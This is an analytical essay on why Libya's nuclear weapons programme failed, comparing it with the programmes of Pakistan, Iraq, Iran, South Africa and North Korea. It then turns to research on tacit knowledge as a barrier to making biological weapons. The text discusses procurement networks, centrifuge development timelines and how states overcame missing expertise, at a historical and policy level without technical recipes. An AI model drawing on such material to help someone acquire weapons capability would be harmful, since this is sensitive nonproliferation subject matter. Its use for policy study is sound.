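Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme on 19 December 2003, after pursuing the bomb on and off for about three decades. It owned a great deal of imported equipment for enriching uranium but, by its own account, had never enriched any. The record only partly supports the popular view that Libya bought everything except the skill to use it, because much of what Libya paid for never arrived, and much of what went wrong had little to do with nuclear skill.

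The fullest public record comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), dated May, described what inspectors had found by then. Reports with the same title followed in August 2004 and in 2008, the last of which closed the investigation. All of them rely heavily on what Libya told the inspectors. The IAEA called Libya's account of its centrifuge work in the 1980s and early 1990s "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that it knew of nothing against the account but lacked the evidence to confirm it. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that in 2007 and 2008 Libya disclosed early dealings it had left out of its first declaration, after members of the smuggling network that supplied it had given inspectors a different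 story.

### What Libya sought and bought

Muammar Gaddafi came to power in 1969. *Libya Nuclear Overview*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists reports that his government tried to buy finished nuclear weapons from China in 1970 and from India in 1978. In 1973 Libya founded an atomic energy authority and tried to buy enrichment machines from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale. The Soviet Union gave limited help, agreeing in 1977 to build a research centre at Tajura with a small reactor, which started up in 1981. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya also imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger.

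Centrifuges cannot use ore concentrate until a chemical plant has converted it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In 1984 Libya ordered a conversion plant, built in movable modules, from a Japanese company. The IAEA's reports differ on whether the modules began to arrive in 1986 or mostly came in 1994. They came without assembly or operating instructions, and Libya did not start assembling most of them until 1998. One module never arrived, nor did the equipment for the last step, which makes the gas. In early 2002 Libya tested the plant without uranium, then moved it to another suburb of Tripoli for secrecy.

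Libya tried three times to obtain centrifuges. In the first attempt, a European expert with relevant experience began helping Libyan scientists design one in the early 1980s. When he left in 1992, they had not produced a working machine.

The second attempt involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme who sold its technology abroad through a smuggling network. In January 1984 he told a senior Libyan official what enrichment would require and offered to sell the technology. The official decided enrichment needed more people, science and industry than Libya had. Talks resumed in 1989, and in January 1991 Khan supplied some design documents and components but no complete machines. Libya later said the information had not been worth the price. The United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

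The third attempt began in 1995 and went furthest. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older model, the L-1, and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of a newer model, the L-2. It then ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts for the L-2s began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. The network used suppliers in 13 countries. American officials put Libya's payments to the network at $100 million, according to a press digest by OODA Loop (2004), a security news site.

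In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. Libya said it had not used them or even checked whether they were credible. This surprised the IAEA, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment, but its inspectors found no evidence of weapons work.

### What inspectors found

Libya planned to connect its L-1 centrifuges in three groups, called cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. It began installing the cascades in late 2000 but moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. According to the IAEA's final report, Libya had completed none of the three by then, although NTI, drawing on an earlier IAEA report, describes the smallest as fully assembled. Libya did run individual L-1s. The final report dates the first successful test to October 2000, and the May 2004 report mentions two successful high-speed tests in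 2002. Libya said none of the tests used uranium.

In January 2004, inspectors saw the L-2 parts still in unopened boxes. The shipments had not included the rotors, the parts that spin, so nobody could have assembled a working centrifuge from what arrived. Libya had also agreed to buy 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride but received only about 2 tonnes.

Libya was better supplied with explicit knowledge. It handed over a compact disk with a full set of L-1 drawings and manuals for assembly and testing, and another with similar material for the L-2. It also had drawings and notes for the bomb, but nobody who could judge them, and it told the IAEA that it would have had to ask the supplier for help. After visiting factories, universities and military institutes, the IAEA concluded that Libya could neither design nor manufacture the components of a weapon.

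Libya did have some of the relevant skills. Its casting and welding institutes had more useful capabilities than its universities, but Libya said the institutes had played no part in the nuclear programme. It also said the body running the programme had no dealings with the organisation that worked on missiles. Even in 2004, when Libya was cooperating fully and had no technical problem to solve, it needed several months to rearrange its 6,367 drums of ore concentrate so that inspectors could count them, partly because it lacked the equipment.

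### Braut-Hegghammer's state that could not manage

*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) draws on documents, fieldwork and interviews with scientists, officials and military officers. It describes a programme in which little worked, including the telephones and photocopiers. Expensive laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Technicians left other instruments in their packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would ruin them. Libya could not filter the water that cooled the Soviet reactor, so sand clogged the pipes.

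Libya trained too few scientists and engineers of its own and hired foreigners, many of them Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Egypt and Libya. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), a summary of her book, adds that some staff stayed away because of the commute and others because they had taken second jobs to make up for poor pay. Laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be expanding. The government could not simply dismiss absentees because it had nobody to replace them.

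She traces all this to how Gaddafi ruled. Dictators who concentrate power weaken the institutions that might challenge them, and Gaddafi went further than most by dismantling much of the state in the 1970s. A state like that can easily decide to build a bomb, but it struggles to plan the work, carry it out or check that anyone is doing it. Gaddafi knew nothing of nuclear science, his scientists reported to him selectively, and he had no realistic idea how long the project would take. She also found that his interest in the bomb rose and fell, and that other concerns often came first.

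Scientists interviewed about a failure may blame the ministry rather than their own ability. But the IAEA's evidence supports her on several points. The conversion plant sat in storage for years. Libya said it lacked records from the 1980s and early 1990s because it had lost them during repeated reorganisations. The official who turned Khan down in 1984 also gave much the same diagnosis at the time, before there was any failure to excuse.

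### Separating the explanations

Libya's handicaps did not all affect the same equipment in the same years, so it is possible to separate them to some extent.

Refusals and sanctions were probably not the main obstacle, because only some of the work stalled when suppliers withdrew and recovered when supplies returned. France cancelled the sale of a large reactor in the 1970s, and a Belgian firm refused to sell Libya a uranium plant in 1982 and, under American pressure, turned down work on a power station in 1984. The embargo of 1992 then disrupted the deal with Khan. But the European expert spent most of his decade in Libya before that embargo, and Khan's network delivered the first complete centrifuges in 1997, while it was still in force. Sanctions may have done more harm indirectly, by pushing Libya away from companies and governments that could openly send engineers for years and towards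 smugglers who mostly shipped equipment.

In the programme's final phase, missing hardware was enough to prevent enrichment, however skilled the staff. If an experienced crew from a working enrichment plant had replaced Libya's team in December 2003, it could have run the two sample L-2 machines but could not have built a third from the parts delivered. It would have had 20 complete machines of the older model for three cascades that needed 92. The main supplier had sent the parts for the other 200 older machines without rotors and magnets, and it is unclear how many of these the network obtained elsewhere. The crew would also have had no plant to make more gas. This phase therefore provides very little evidence about how much a lack of skill held Libya back.

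Some of Libya's technical documents were also incomplete. In the 1980s it acquired detailed microfiche designs for four nuclear facilities, including a plant for extracting plutonium. The IAEA found that the core and sensitive parts were missing. They were missing because information had been withheld, not because Libya lacked tacit knowledge.

If the problem was instead state incapacity, ordinary tasks should have failed as often as nuclear ones. Broken telephones, empty laboratories and sand in the reactor's pipes fit that explanation well, and a shortage of bomb-making know-how cannot explain any of them. Filtering sand out of water, for example, is something engineers elsewhere know how to do. If a lack of specialised tacit knowledge had been the only problem, Libya should have run an orderly programme that failed at the unfamiliar steps.

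The clearest sign of missing tacit knowledge is that Libya had manuals for assembling and testing the L-1 but did not run any of the assembled machines it received in 1997 until 2000. Inspectors also took samples from crashed rotor parts in Libya's stock, which suggests the kind of trial and error by which Iran's engineers learned, though the IAEA does not explain how the parts were damaged. Poor management could also explain the three-year delay, and the IAEA does not say how many people worked on the machine, when Libya acquired the manuals, or how much of the delay came from waiting for power supplies and other equipment.

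Libya's failure with the European expert is harder to explain by a lack of tacit knowledge, because Libya had contact with this experienced person for about ten years without getting a working centrifuge. He may not have known every step, just as the British veterans of Los Alamos did not. But Collins's laser builders needed far less help, because they already had working laboratories and colleagues who came to work. Libya needed those as well as an expert, and the expert could not supply them.

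Libya's programme stopped only a year after the main shipments began, but this early exit matters less than it might seem. Gaddafi claimed in 2009 that Libya had been close to a bomb, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), but the IAEA found that it could neither make the gas nor machine the parts of a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer also concludes that it never got close. Because the programme ended early, nobody can know whether Libya would have managed to run a large enrichment plant if all the parts had arrived.

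Libya's poor results may also have contributed to its decision to abandon the programme, since a government gives up less by ending a project that is failing. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British coercion, attributes the decision to outside threats and reassurances. Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's book, points to unrest at home and to Libyan studies that doubted whether the bomb would be useful. NTI adds the programme's cost and slow progress. If poor results did contribute, they helped to cause the early end that now makes them hard to interpret.

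### How much the Khan network taught

Libya's programme was not strictly isolated. Its scientists worked closely with foreign colleagues on uranium chemistry between 1983 and 1986, and the Soviet Union had contracts to provide training at Tajura. The Khan network sold training along with hardware. Libya told the IAEA that foreign experts had trained its staff in Africa, Europe, the Middle East and Asia in subjects such as welding, gas handling, power systems and quality control. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, which draws on the prosecution of a Swiss family of engineers, reports that they gave the centrifuge programme technical data and training. A German engineer, Gotthard Lerch, went to prison in 2008 after a prosecutor said he had sold Libya "highly exclusive special knowledge" for $4.7 million.

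This contact was more limited than it sounds. By Libya's account, none of the training included practice in assembling or operating a centrifuge. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Libya had sent nuclear workers to week-long courses in Dubai. The Glasgow physicists, who were already experts, had needed more than a week with their Russian colleague. In the mid-1980s, four Libyan students went to Eastern Europe to study the chemistry needed to make uranium hexafluoride, but completed only three months of a planned year. The Swiss family had relied on technical help from the Khan network, so some of Libya's teachers were passing on what others had taught them.

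Libya had some reason to play down the training it received. In 2004 it was trying to persuade the world that its programme had been at an early stage, and it was still concealing its early meetings with Khan. By August 2004 the IAEA had found nothing that contradicted Libya's account of the training, though it was still making inquiries. If the account is right, the network taught the general industrial skills that Libya's own institutes should have provided and left out the specialised practice. That would have suited the network commercially, since a customer who could run the machines alone would have needed it less.

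### Could a turnkey bomb factory have worked?

Khan apparently promised Libya more than centrifuges. Dennis describes the offer as a turnkey system, a complete installation for producing nuclear weapons that is ready to switch on. He doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and asks whether Khan was going to set up an outpost of the Pakistani weapons complex there. Gaddafi had already bought sophisticated Western arms that nobody in his forces could operate. Dennis argues that even if the whole system had arrived, Libya would still have depended on its supplier for the skills needed to assemble a weapon.

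For the weapon itself, the evidence favours Dennis's argument. Libya admitted it had nobody who could evaluate the designs, and the IAEA found none of the industry needed to build a weapon from them.

It is harder to judge whether Libya could have run an enrichment plant, because it had already bought one complex nuclear installation from a foreign supplier. The Soviet Union built the Tajura centre, trained its staff and signed contracts to help operate and maintain it. Between 1984 and 1990 Libya used the reactor to irradiate small uranium samples, and it extracted a tiny amount of plutonium from at least two of them. So a complicated plant could function in Libya, despite the clogged pipes, while its supplier stayed involved. Khan's network would have had to provide the same support for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, secretly and for years. It had begun some preparation. Libyan engineers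 visited another African country to study the complete set of supporting equipment for the L-2 plant, but that equipment never reached Libya.

Dennis's point about dependence goes beyond skill, because foreigners who fill a gap in know-how can also be caught, inform on the customer or cheat it. In October 2003 British and American ships intercepted a German vessel carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya's renunciation followed about two months later. Members of the Swiss Tinner family also took part in a secret operation to supply Libya and Iran with damaged equipment, according to NTI's summary of a *New York Times* report. Dennis had suggested that such sabotage would be easy to imagine. A team with its own experience might notice a faulty part, but one that relied on the seller to explain the equipment probably would not. Trading with the network reduced Libya's isolation but gave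 other governments more ways to discover the programme and interfere with it.

### What one failure can establish

Comparing Libya with Iran helps a little, since both countries bought from the same network. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of the equipment that Libya had left in Dubai. Albright and Hinderstein judge that Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. Similar designs and parts led to a working technology in Iran but only a few test runs in Libya, which suggests that the outcome depended on the recipient as much as on the goods. The two countries also differed in their institutions, industry, number of engineers and time spent on the problem, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

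Libya's failure shows that money and access to the black market are not enough to guarantee a state a bomb. It also suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only thing missing, since Libya failed at tasks that many ordinary technicians could have taught. The case does not show how long a lack of nuclear know-how would delay a competent government. Measuring that would require a state with working institutions and a full set of equipment but no experienced helpers, and Libya met none of these conditions.

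## A barrier or a delay: how other isolated programmes filled the gap

Pakistan, South Africa, North Korea, Iraq and Iran all got further than Libya, and each found some way round its shortage of experienced people.

A barrier stops a programme however much time and money its government is prepared to spend, whereas a hindrance makes the work slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, which a government may accept if it wants the result badly enough. Dennis's phrase "show slower" implies that missing tacit knowledge is a hindrance.

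Dennis's main reason is that people can create the knowledge afresh, as the designers at Los Alamos did and Soviet and British teams did after them. In his words, it "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". But he says a government needs resources, time, a civil nuclear power programme and the will to put the bomb first. If it has them all, he thinks stopping it will be difficult, and he gives North Korea as his example. Libya had money and three decades, but no nuclear power station and no steady interest in the project.

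A delay can still end a programme if war, a change of policy or discovery by a hostile government comes before the work is finished. The same missing skill might therefore only slow one state's programme but end another's, depending on how much time each has.

### Pakistan: an expert comes home

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972 and had some centrifuge work under way by 1975. That year Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later sold nuclear technology to Libya, stole centrifuge designs and information about suppliers for Pakistan. He was a metallurgist at a Dutch company that did contract work on centrifuges. An expert who brings home both the designs and experience of working with them ought to be the best remedy for missing tacit knowledge.

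R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the State Department, thinks that Khan probably slowed Pakistan down. In his chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014, edited by Henry Sokolski), Kemp writes that the stolen drawings were for an advanced machine, far harder to make than the kind most countries start with, and lacked the manufacturing specifications that would have hinted at the difficulty. Pakistan's engineers made one compromise after another until their machine performed worse than those that countries usually develop by themselves.

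Kemp bases this on histories of the programme and on statements by its former head and its chief scientist. Participants may have their own views about who deserves the credit, and nobody can observe how Pakistan would have done without Khan. But the explanation is plausible, because someone who works for one contractor sees only part of a technology, as the British veterans of Los Alamos had seen only part of the bomb. Theft made the gap harder to fill, because Pakistan could not realistically ask the Dutch what a drawing had left out, whereas the laser builders Collins studied could telephone the source laboratory when their machine failed.

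Pakistan may also have received explicit knowledge from China. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis sees little sign that this sped up the work, since Pakistan still had to learn how to build what the blueprints described.

Pakistan first tested a nuclear bomb in May 1998, 26 years after deciding to seek one. It probably needed less time than that, because the test was a response to Indian tests earlier the same month, and Pakistan may have been able to build a weapon years before.

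### Iraq and Iran: hired specialists

For most of the 1980s, Saddam Hussein's scientists worked under his ban on seeking help from abroad. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981, Braut-Hegghammer writes, he became more determined to get the bomb, but the programme made little progress. In 1985 the leading scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they could see they would miss the deadline. Competing agencies blamed one another in day-long meetings, and nobody was willing to tell Saddam.

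When the scientists could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency that belonged to Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately held up the work, though he never did. He also ignored the rule against foreign help, and in the late 1980s Iraq bought equipment from Germany and other countries.

Foreigners also supplied know-how. Kemp reports that highly experienced German engineers helped Iraq's centrifuge programme, and he names Iraq and South Africa as the only programmes where foreign help was sound enough and early enough to bring forward a useful centrifuge capability. He adds that such consultants help most when they give practical guidance in person and bring well-annotated design documents. These cases are the strongest support in his history for the argument from tacit knowledge,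 since experienced people sped up the work, which stolen drawings had not done in Pakistan.

Iraq is less useful for measuring how much foreign help mattered, because the programme got new management at about the same time. Braut-Hegghammer says the programme was beginning to make some progress after its reorganisation, but no one can now tell how much of that was due to Kamil's management and how much to the Germans' help.

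Saddam invaded Kuwait in the summer of 1990, and the war that followed ended the programme. Between the invasion and the war, Iraq launched a crash effort, and Kamil wrongly told Saddam that it was on the verge of producing a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that without the invasion Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s. If she is right, the years Iraq lost to infighting and self-reliance would only have delayed a weapon had Saddam not started a war.

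Isolation did help to conceal how Iraq was enriching uranium. Dennis notes that Iraq was also enriching it with a type of machine that Americans had used in the Second World War, and that intelligence agencies had assumed a modern state would start from the point others had reached. They misjudged Iraq because they did not know how skilled its staff were. Dennis doubts that Iraq could have become a major producer with that method.

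Dennis reads a November 2011 IAEA report, and the commentary on it, as showing that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist for one narrow task, teaching its staff about specialised detonators. The United States had paid for programmes to prevent this kind of recruitment, but they appear not to have stopped him. Dennis allows that Iran might have managed without the scientist. He also points out that secrecy creates a problem no adviser could solve, because without a nuclear test Iran would not know whether it had a working device.

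Iraq's and Iran's use of hired foreign specialists is consistent with Carrigan's finding that successful states almost never rely on foreigners for a significant part of the work. Iraq never finished a weapon, and Iran's adviser taught a single speciality to a large native workforce. Such specialists seem to save a capable team some time on a particular step. Libya had a European expert for ten years but no capable team for him to help.

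### South Africa: learning in the open

Carrigan's main example of a state that trained its own people is South Africa. By the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory of a peaceful nuclear programme but had never run one. It sent them to Western laboratories, which welcomed them because of colonial ties and because the United States wanted to share the benefits of civil nuclear energy. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the country's Atomic Energy Board, told Carrigan that some students went abroad for postgraduate training in the early 1960s and that a few of them worked at nuclear facilities. Stumpf worked on a German reactor programme at Karlsruhe. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them later ran the Board too.

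Some of South Africa's trainees worked beside veterans of the Manhattan Project, though most of what they learned was about peaceful technology. South Africa then developed its own training to rely less on other countries. Its engineers also developed their own enrichment process, different from the centrifuge, which produced the uranium for its bombs. The country began work on nuclear explosives in about 1974 and had its first device by about 1979. The government dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s.

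Secrecy hindered South Africa little when it most needed teachers, because that teaching was open and legal. It had to work alone only on the parts of a weapon that have no civil counterpart, and by then it had experienced staff and institutions. Carrigan finds the same pattern in almost every successful nuclear state.

She criticises Western governments because, after the Cold War, they paid to keep Russian weapons scientists from leaving but did little to monitor who was entering Russia to learn. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

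### North Korea: reinvention without much help

North Korea's programme comes closest to doing the work by itself, although it was not completely isolated. Soviet institutes had trained many of its early nuclear scientists, and Khan later sold it centrifuge technology. But Kemp records that North Korea started with plutonium and only later turned to centrifuges, so Khan's help does not account for its first bombs.

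North Korea began building the reactor that produced its plutonium in about 1980 and first tested a weapon in 2006. Technical difficulty was not the only thing that set the pace over those 26 years, which included long stretches of diplomacy. The case supports Dennis because isolation did not stop a government that put the bomb ahead of nearly everything else, but it is weak evidence of how much of the delay came from missing know-how.

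### Kemp's small teams

Kemp (2014) made a more general case that the delay is short. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, published in International Security, he argued that nearly all states could now develop the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. His evidence was the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and declassified American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he put the number of programmes at 21 and said he had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

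Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume describes American and British programmes that started in 1960 with engineers who had modest educations and essentially no relevant experience. Neither programme had more than 15 technical staff, and each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. The slowest independent programme on record was Australia's, which started with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years to get a group of machines working together. Across all the programmes with known dates, the average time to a design ready for production was 25 months, give or take 11. Most of these programmes date from the 1960s and 1970s, before desktop computers and modern machine tools.

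Kemp's account of how the centrifuge spread shows that many of his independent teams had some help. This weakens the case that a lack of tacit knowledge is only a minor obstacle, which is what the success of one team suggests: fifteen novices did in a little over a year what Libya failed to do in twenty. German and Austrian scientists captured by the Soviet army worked with Soviet colleagues on a successful design and perfected it in 1953. The prisoners went home in 1956 knowing its principles. Within a year West Germany had hired two of them, American intelligence had interviewed one, and Dutch designers had learned the basic ideas from one in a long talk at a conference. In 1958 the American government brought one of them, Gernot Zippe, to the United States to rebuild the Soviet machine.

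So the first transfers depended on people. Then the government published Zippe's reports, and over the next two decades programmes started in nine more countries, including Israel, France, Japan and Brazil. Kemp says almost all of them based their research on those reports. The know-how had become explicit within a few years, as the know-how for PCR later did through a machine. Kemp's history is therefore more a case of most tacit knowledge becoming explicit, at least for a basic centrifuge, than a refutation of the idea of tacit knowledge.

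The two fastest programmes, the American and the British, were not very isolated. The American team began work in the country where Zippe had just rebuilt the machine, and by Kemp's own account the United States deliberately gave the technology to Britain in 1960. Australia, which started in 1965 when the reports were already public, is a fairer guide to what a small team can do at a distance. The six years it took may be due more to its tiny staff than to a lack of knowledge.

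Kemp measured only the time states took to develop a centrifuge. To get a bomb, a state must still build and run an enrichment plant, then design and make a weapon from what the plant produces. His figures leave out the skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi found among warhead designers and factory workers. But many states that could have gone further chose not to. Kemp says that most countries seem satisfied with having the capability in reserve. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built weapons.

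Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely welcomed the argument. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts 13 of the 20 states as having built enrichment facilities without outside help. He also stresses, as Kemp concedes, that technology controls still delay a state by forcing it to develop the machine at home and deal with every problem as it arises. They also make high-performance centrifuges harder to get. This is in effect Dennis's "show slower" argument with a smaller estimate of the delay.

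Kemp says that states must still know how to run a research and development programme, and he thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

### Hymans: bad management, not missing knowledge

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans made that obstacle his main explanation for why later programmes have been neither quicker nor more successful than earlier ones, even though nuclear knowledge and equipment have spread around the world.

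McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) give his figures in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book. All seven states that tried to get the bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, and they took 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and Iran's outcome was still open.

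Hymans attributes the change to the kind of state that was now trying to build nuclear weapons. He argues that scientists and engineers do good work when managers respect their professional judgment and don't interfere. Established rules and independent offices can protect them from an impatient leader. Neo-patrimonial states, where power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler, lack this protection, and the ruler's interference damages the professionalism that the project needs. In Yugoslavia, for example, Tito ordered his generals to match India's 1974 test, without success. Hymans contrasts such cases with China, where, according to a Carnegie Endowment review of his book (2013), Mao pushed hard for the bomb but a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to run the project.

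The older programmes give Hymans some support against the argument from tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union and France also had no extensive contact with earlier bomb designers, yet they took only four and five years. A lack of such contact therefore can't by itself explain why later states were slower.

Reviewers admired Hymans's book, but not all of them accepted his explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann thought the book should have paid closer attention to rival accounts of success and failure. Gaurav Kampani was not convinced the evidence showed that bad, meddling leaders had caused the failures. One obvious rival explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, the year the slowdown begins, and brought new inspections and penalties. Hymans considers the treaty, along with alliances, threats of attack, money and leaders' determination, and judges that none explains the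 slowdown well enough.

Iraq fits his theory only in part. It had weak institutions, but Braut-Hegghammer found that scientists ran both the Iraqi and Libyan programmes without interference from the ruler for most of the time, and that Iraq's began to make some progress only after Saddam's brutal son-in-law took over. She argues that the rulers had too little control because the state gave them no way to find out what their scientists were doing. Both accounts blame management, but his implies that a dictator should interfere less, and hers that he should supervise more closely.

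I would put more weight on institutions in general than on meddling in particular. Reinvention depends on good management, because a team has to run trials, keep records of what failed, retain the people who learned from it and report bad news before the next step depends on it. Iraqi scientists who spent their days assigning blame were not doing those things, so their isolation set them back further. Poor management and missing tacit knowledge are therefore hard to treat as competing explanations, since management determines how quickly a programme can make up for the knowledge it lacks.

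Kemp's findings and Hymans's could both be right. The centrifuge may have become easy enough for a small, well-run group of engineers to build in the same decades in which the states that most wanted a bomb became less able to run such a group. Chase, one of the reviewers, concludes from this that developed states such as Japan and South Korea are best placed to build a bomb quickly. States with poor institutions will probably take a long time, which he thinks gives other governments less reason to consider a preventive attack.

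### When outside help fails

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that foreign help can fail, or even set a programme back, when the recipient has little capacity to absorb it.

Khan's customers show how that could happen. Kemp says that they received incomplete and unreliable assistance, and that Khan directed them to the same troublesome design Pakistan had started with. Experienced engineers might have noticed that the machine was needlessly difficult and chosen a simpler one, but a buyer without them had no way to judge and could spend years and a good deal of money on the wrong machine. Kemp allows that dealing with the black market may have helped these programmes in a different way, by bringing them more funding and more support from their leaders.

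Yet programmes' results only loosely matched their capacity. Pakistan had enough capable people to build a bomb eventually, but by Kemp's account the drawings held it back. The German engineers sped up Iraq's programme despite its chaotic institutions. The quality of the help seems to have mattered as well as the quality of the recipient, and experienced people working alongside the staff helped more than documents did.

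Experts disagree most directly about Iran. Kemp believes that it would almost certainly have succeeded without foreign help, since it had a centrifuge programme before it dealt with Khan. Albright and Hinderstein thought that it probably needed Khan's network. Iran began centrifuge work in 1985 and announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactors. Those 21 years are many times Kemp's average for unaided programmes. The dates alone don't show whether the help slowed Iran down, as Kemp's reading of Pakistan would suggest, or Iran learned more slowly than the countries in his sample and so may have needed the help.

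### Six programmes compared

The dates below are approximate. Each period ends with a first test or first device where there was one.

| Programme | Contact with practitioners | Main route to know-how | Years taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's work in the Dutch industry; Chinese blueprints, by press accounts | Returning expert, then reinvention | 26 (1972–1998) | Tested a weapon |
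| South Africa | Trainees in Western civil laboratories; some German engineers | Study abroad, then reinvention | About 5 (1974–1979) | Built weapons, then dismantled them |
| North Korea | Soviet training in civil nuclear science; later, Khan | Reinvention | About 26 (1980–2006) | Tested a weapon |
| Iraq | Little until the late 1980s, then German engineers | Reinvention, then hired specialists | About 10 (1981–1991) | War ended the programme |
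| Iran | Khan's network; training in Russia; a former Soviet adviser | Purchase, then trial and error | 21 (1985–2006) to reactor-grade uranium | No weapon by 2013 |
| Libya | One European expert; short courses abroad | Purchase | About 30, on and off, to 2003 | Gave up the programme |

South Africa had the most thorough training and was the quickest, as the argument from tacit knowledge predicts. It also had better institutions and more industry than most of the others, so the argument from management predicts the same result. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

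These timelines are also less certain than they look, partly because they depend heavily on what counts as the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi give China about nine years, while the Carnegie review says that China's test came after about five. Averages such as Hymans's 17 years cover only successful programmes, so they omit any time that failed programmes lost to problems their staff could not solve. His figure for the period since 1970 rests on three countries.

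The evidence on how programmes filled the gap also has a success bias. Carrigan looked at states that built weapons or made significant progress, and found that they had sent scientists abroad. But Libya, which never built a weapon, sent students abroad too. We can't tell how much foreign study helps without knowing how often failed programmes tried it, and historians have written much less about those. Kemp's directors are also mostly people whose machines worked, and they had some reason to remember the work as their own.

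The table includes only programmes that outsiders know about, and outsiders have missed a lot. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States learned of it only about 34 years later, when Russia disclosed it. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American intelligence was confident that China had no centrifuge technology, though work had started there in 1961. Inspectors learned of Iraq's centrifuges only after the 1991 war. These were all large or closely watched states. A smaller government that tried in secret, failed and gave up would probably have left no trace, and omitting such failures would make isolation look like less of a handicap than it was. Omitting governments that succeeded in secret but stopped short of a weapon would have the opposite effect.

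## Biological weapons: hands-on skill, internal secrecy and AI tutors

In the nuclear cases, secrecy did harm mainly by cutting teams off from experts abroad. Research on biological weapons suggests that it also stops a programme's own staff from teaching one another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, made this argument in a 2012 article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and a 2014 book of the same title. She spent two years in Kazakhstan studying what remained of the Soviet programme, and she and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians and managers.

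### Skill that stays in one laboratory

Microbes and the equipment for growing them have medical and industrial uses, so they are much easier to buy than enriched uranium or plutonium. Many officials have concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. In 2015 Daniel Gerstein, a former American homeland security official, wrote that the world was "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack.

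Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such warnings overlook the main difficulty, which is knowledge. Microbes are alive, so they change over time and react to their surroundings and handling, and two people who follow the same instructions may get different results. Experience with one microbe also helps little with another, so a group that switches microbes has to start learning again.

Her interviews give some idea of how long the learning takes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she described Vector, a Soviet virology institute founded in the 1970s near Novosibirsk. Its director was a famous smallpox specialist and its staff were strong academic virologists, but they still needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from weapons scientists from another institute. American veterans, who had started with nobody to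 learn from, told her that they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. Both figures are recollections, and "knowing enough" is a loose standard, but the gap fits the argument that teachers save time.

Scientific papers leave out much of this knowledge. In 2012 the journal *Science* published a controversial study of bird flu, and some people feared that terrorists could repeat the work by reading it. The article was eight pages long, but Philip Egert notes in his review of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) that the team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four carrying it out.

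Experts may not notice how much they know. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists, an interviewer asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to talk through the work, and at every stage he added another skill they would need, until he decided it was not so simple. Veterans of the American biological weapons programme changed their minds in the same way. Her questions may have prompted these changes, but the laser builders Collins studied also could not always say what mattered in their own work.

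Some of the knowledge was spread across teams, with no single member holding all of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with the Western policy of paying former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes. She later concluded that where knowledge was spread across a team, the payments had kept together the people who could restart a weapons programme.

### What secrecy does inside a programme

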